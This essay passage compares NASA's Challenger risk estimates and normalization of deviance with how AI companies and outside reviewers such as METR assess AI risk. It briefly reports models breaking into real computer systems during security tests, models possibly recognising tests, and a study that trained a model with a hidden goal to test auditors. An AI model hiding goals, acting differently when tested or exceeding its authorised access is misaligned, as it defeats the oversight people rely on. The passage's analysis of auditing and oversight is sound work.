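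The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber O-rings that should have sealed the joint had stiffened in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, and wrote an appendix on how safe people at NASA had believed the shuttle was.

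Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The shuttle's record gave little support to the managers' estimate that the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the Challenger launch. A run of 24 safe flights would happen 79% of the time if the risk was 1 in 100, and almost always if it was 1 in 100,000, so the record favored the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.27. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two was 39% at a risk of 1 in 100, and less than one in a million at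 1 in 100,000.

So the managers were badly overconfident, but this doesn't show why. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source of the estimate | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
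| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The independent engineer gave the highest figure, and the manufacturer's engineers gave a figure about 33 times lower than that of Marshall's engineers. This fits motivated reasoning, but the manufacturer's engineers also knew the engines best, and the figures came from a few people rather than a survey. Feynman (1987) later described asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance of an engine failure. The engineers wrote about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he couldn't quantify it, and gave 1 in 100,000 only when Feynman pressed him.

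Feynman found the changes in NASA's safety rules as worrying as the numbers. One rule, borrowed from civil aviation, allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two test engines had run twice as long without failing. When cracks appeared in a turbine's blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds. Keeping the twofold margin would have limited them to about 690 seconds. Defenders of the new limit pointed out that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of this was 1,900. But two others that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. Officials also argued that a crack wasn't a failure unless the blade broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

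Each of these changes made it easier to keep flying and came with an argument that might have convinced a neutral listener. Kunda's account would predict this of people who want to launch and need reasons they can accept. Feynman left open whether managers believed their figure or only used it to reassure the government and keep NASA's funding, in which case it was exaggeration rather than bias.

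### Motive or routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the agency's rules and had not knowingly risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule. Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed the damage, decided that the joint had enough margin, and recommended flying again. When they found more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". Engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had approved earlier flights in the same way.

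The two accounts differ most over the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers objected, and after a private discussion Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The Rogers Commission concluded that they did so under pressure from NASA, a major customer they wanted to please. Some of the engineers felt they had been asked to prove the launch unsafe, when NASA normally expected proof that a launch was safe. If so, NASA was applying a double standard, like a manager who checks only the report she dislikes. Vaughan replies that NASA always demanded quantitative evidence, and that the engineers' evidence was weak.

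They were weak partly because nobody that evening put the undamaged flights on the same graph as the damaged ones. Wishful thinking can't explain this error, because the engineers who wanted to stop the launch made it too, and the full graph would have made their case much stronger. They had only a few hours to prepare. O-rings had been damaged on both warm and cold days, so the damaged flights alone showed no clear link with temperature. The Rogers Commission later counted all the flights. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold launches being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The racing case that the risk analysts and Paris students worked on teaches the same lesson.

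Vaughan's account also gained support in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up after insulating foam had damaged its wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The pattern had continued under a new generation of managers, but so had the pressure to keep to a schedule, and Vaughan doesn't deny that this pressure shaped NASA's routines. People who want to launch may loosen a standard, and colleagues with no strong preference may then apply the looser standard because it's the rule.

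The shuttle's software shows that this drift wasn't inevitable. A separate group tested every program as a suspicious customer would, and treated each error it found as serious. Feynman found that standards there had not slipped, although the programmers worked for the same agency under the same budget. The programmers did have an advantage, because they could run a program thousands of times on the ground, while engineers could learn how O-rings behaved in flight only by flying.

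Some launches could still have been justified with an honest estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. Feynman compared the astronauts to test pilots, who should know the risks they take. He objected that NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner, and one of the seven people who died on Challenger was a schoolteacher.

### What people inside and outside AI companies expect

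With AI, there is no long record of flights to check the estimates against, and people's expectations differ a great deal with where they work. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed its own staff and the American public. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. The main differences, from Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, were:

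| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say AI cuts the time for tasks it suits to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |

Both groups could be right about their own work, since AI can do more of a programmer's job than a nurse's. The Nobel-level discovery is a better test because everyone was predicting the same thing. Staff have a financial reason to expect rapid progress, but they also use the newest models all day. Not all their expectations would help sell AI, since people in both groups who expected it to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, so the staff who responded may have been the more enthusiastic ones.

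The Pew Research Center (2025) reported that 56% of American AI experts and 17% of other adults in its 2024 surveys expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. About 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with about 40% of those at private companies.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is one of the largest surveys of AI researchers about catastrophic risk. In late 2023, they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they had contacted. The median researcher put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, even though people who have made a career of building AI have an obvious reason to prefer a lower number.

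The same survey shows how much such estimates can depend on a question's wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked other respondents, chosen at random, about machines that could do every occupation, the forecast gave an even chance by 2116. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the two dates should be close. The respondents had nothing to gain from giving a later date for one wording than for the other.

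### Why a convenient belief isn't proof of bias

Working at a company may lead people to adopt beliefs that suit it, but people who already hold those beliefs may also be more likely to join. Suppose 2,000 out of 10,000 engineers think a company's approach to AI is sound. If 10% of them join it, along with 1% of the other 8,000, the company will have 200 believers and 80 doubters. About 71% of its staff will think its approach is sound, compared with 20% of the engineers it recruited from, without anyone having changed their mind. If half the doubters then resign, the figure rises to 83%.

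*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the community of people worried about AI, so they held that worry long before the company was worth a trillion dollars. In September 2026, a researcher resigned because he thought the company was being reckless.

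Selection explains what people believed when they joined, but not why they still believe it. Someone who joined for good reasons in 2021 may now own shares that give her a financial reason not to change her mind. To separate selection from motivated reasoning, researchers could ask people the same questions before they join, after a year, and after their shares rise or fall in value. They could also show people two versions of the same safety test, one with a reassuring result and one with an alarming result, and ask how good the method is.

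The same test applies to the companies' critics. A safety researcher's field attracts more money and talent when people think the danger is great. A campaigner who has spent years calling for a halt would find it painful to decide that a halt wasn't needed, and an academic who has told audiences for a decade that AI is overhyped has a reputation to protect. Critics, too, may have chosen their work because of what they already believed. If a critic rejects a company's staff survey because it had few respondents, it helps to ask whether she would have rejected it if the staff had reported alarming results.

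People can also invent a motive for almost any statement about AI. If an executive calls the technology dangerous, someone will say that he wants it to sound powerful or hopes that regulation will hurt smaller rivals. If he calls it safe, someone will say that he wants to avoid regulation. Since people can find a motive for either statement, finding one doesn't show which is biased. As Ballantyne would say of Aksel's father at the music contest, a stake in the result is a reason to give someone's word less weight but not to believe the opposite.

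### What company leaders have said about their own incentives

Leaders of AI companies have often acknowledged that people shouldn't simply trust them. When OpenAI's founders announced it as a non-profit in 2015, they wrote that freedom from financial obligations would help them focus on benefiting people. In June 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Bloomberg conference that no one person should be trusted with the technology and that the board's ability to fire him was important. The board fired him that November, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The staff may have been right that the board had made a mistake, but many of them also owned shares in the company, so the episode doesn't show whether their judgment or their financial interest mattered more.

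Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, introduced the company's assessment of its own progress (Anthropic, 2026) by writing, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The assessment includes commentary from a trust that helps oversee the company.

Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave a longer answer in October to a critic who had listed actions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's stated concern for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei agreed that some of the examples were mistakes. He wrote that something would be wrong if people didn't harshly criticise companies of Anthropic's size, and he called "strong antibodies against corporate power" healthy. But he thought the company's sacrifices for safety, such as supporting a Californian AI law and blocking biological misuse, far outweighed the critic's list.

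Making a personal sacrifice for a belief is good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of unbiased judgment, since the chief executives who held their stock options too long also risked their own money on what they believed.

Amodei also defended the strategy behind many of the actions on the list. He argues that a company can raise safety standards across the industry by showing that responsible development works, and that it has much more influence if its own models are among the best. If he is right, what is good for Anthropic's business is often good for safety. That makes the argument convenient for the company, but he says the company has held it for many years, and it may be correct. The most useful evidence would be whether competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices, and whether they would have adopted them anyway. The company could also say in advance what would persuade it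 that the strategy had failed, as Tetlock asked his experts to do with their forecasts.

We can't tell from any of these statements whether money has affected a particular decision. A leader can sincerely say that companies have bad incentives and still think the evidence justifies this year's launch, for the reason Kelly gives in the argument about particular judgments.

### What carries over from the experiments

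The experiments on professionals tested councillors, forensic evaluators, judges and risk analysts rather than the heads of AI companies, but some of their findings probably apply to AI leaders too. Forensic evaluators favoured the side that had hired them, especially when the scoring depended more on their judgment. Someone deciding whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe has even fewer scoring rules to follow. AI researchers presumably do well on reasoning tests, but there is little reason to think this protects them from myside bias.

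AI researchers' expertise has limits too. They can often find out within days whether a change has improved a model's test scores, so they can become very good at predicting such results. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting catastrophes, including the critics who predict one and the sceptics who dismiss the idea.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. Most participants spent a few minutes alone on a problem that had no consequences for them, while a company may spend weeks on a decision and have several teams argue about it. Mercier and Sperber would expect this debate to help if some of the people involved disagree, but it may not help much if everyone joined for the same reason and owns shares in the company.

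People also can't identify the most biased executive by asking who denies being biased, because the risk analysts' blind spots didn't predict their errors. Humble and confident answers in an interview are therefore both poor evidence of good judgment.

### Company self-assessment and outside review

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has reviewed parts of them. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed about the risk but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of staff who used the model, and METR considered the questions poorly framed and too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion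 on that evidence alone, but that later tests and experience had shown that the model couldn't do the research.

The miscounted answer helped Anthropic's case, but one such error could easily be an accident. To show bias, someone would have to find that the company's errors usually favor it.

Self-assessments can also contain bad news. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that in its next report the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways its reasoning could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

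Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that "low" rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was correct, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

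A careful reader should reject a bad argument for a conclusion but still accept the conclusion if other evidence supports it. People who reason from what they want tend to judge the argument by its conclusion. The reviewers' doubts about the methods also limit how much their agreement should reassure anyone. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the risk is low, and a reviewer who relies on the company's own documents agrees with its "low" rating. If she would agree 95% of the time when the rating is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, her agreement should raise your confidence only to about 91%. If she would agree with a wrong rating just 20% of the time, your confidence should rise to about 98%.

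METR's access to evidence has varied between reviews, and so has Anthropic's control over what it publishes:

| METR's review in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, research ability of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Information from Anthropic, with a few tests by METR | To review and edit it |
| October, misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | To veto or redact it, though it redacted nothing |
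| November, automated research | Extensive internal data | To redact non-public information |

METR was not paid for the September review (METR, 2026). Before the November review, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team had, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

With this access, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but added in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research since the previous report. A company can have good reasons for this, because nobody knew how to write such rules in advance. Amodei has defended other changes to the company's safety policy as necessary for flexibility, but NASA's engineers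 also had good-sounding reasons. It would be useful to know whether the changes ever make it harder for the company to proceed, and whether it makes them before or after a model nears the threshold.

Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing, so the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

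Outside review can help even before the reviewer reaches an opinion. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff collecting transcripts for METR in August discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic blames the quick automated search it had used, and nothing suggests that anybody wanted to miss the fourth incident. Without a reason to look again, such as an outside review, a company might never find this kind of error.

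### What makes a reviewer independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to serve as a check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those people. It refuses payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic could withdraw their access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

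These are reasonable grounds for caution, but like an executive's shares, they don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong. METR may want to stay on good terms with Anthropic, but an organisation that studies dangerous AI also gets more attention when it finds evidence of danger. The forensic evaluators give a better reason to worry about the arrangement, because their scores differed depending on which side they worked for, even though both sides paid the same fee. Refusing the companies' money therefore doesn't guarantee impartiality.

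Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment that changed this system for a random selection of factories. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Some of the original auditors were presumably lying rather than fooling themselves, but the new rules would discourage both.

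An AI company that chose and paid its own auditor would recreate Gujarat's old system. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic did choose it.

Measurements are harder to repeat with AI. An inspector can test the smoke from a chimney again, but there is no agreed way to measure misalignment. Companies could instead plant a known problem and see whether the auditors find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had only the access an ordinary customer has.
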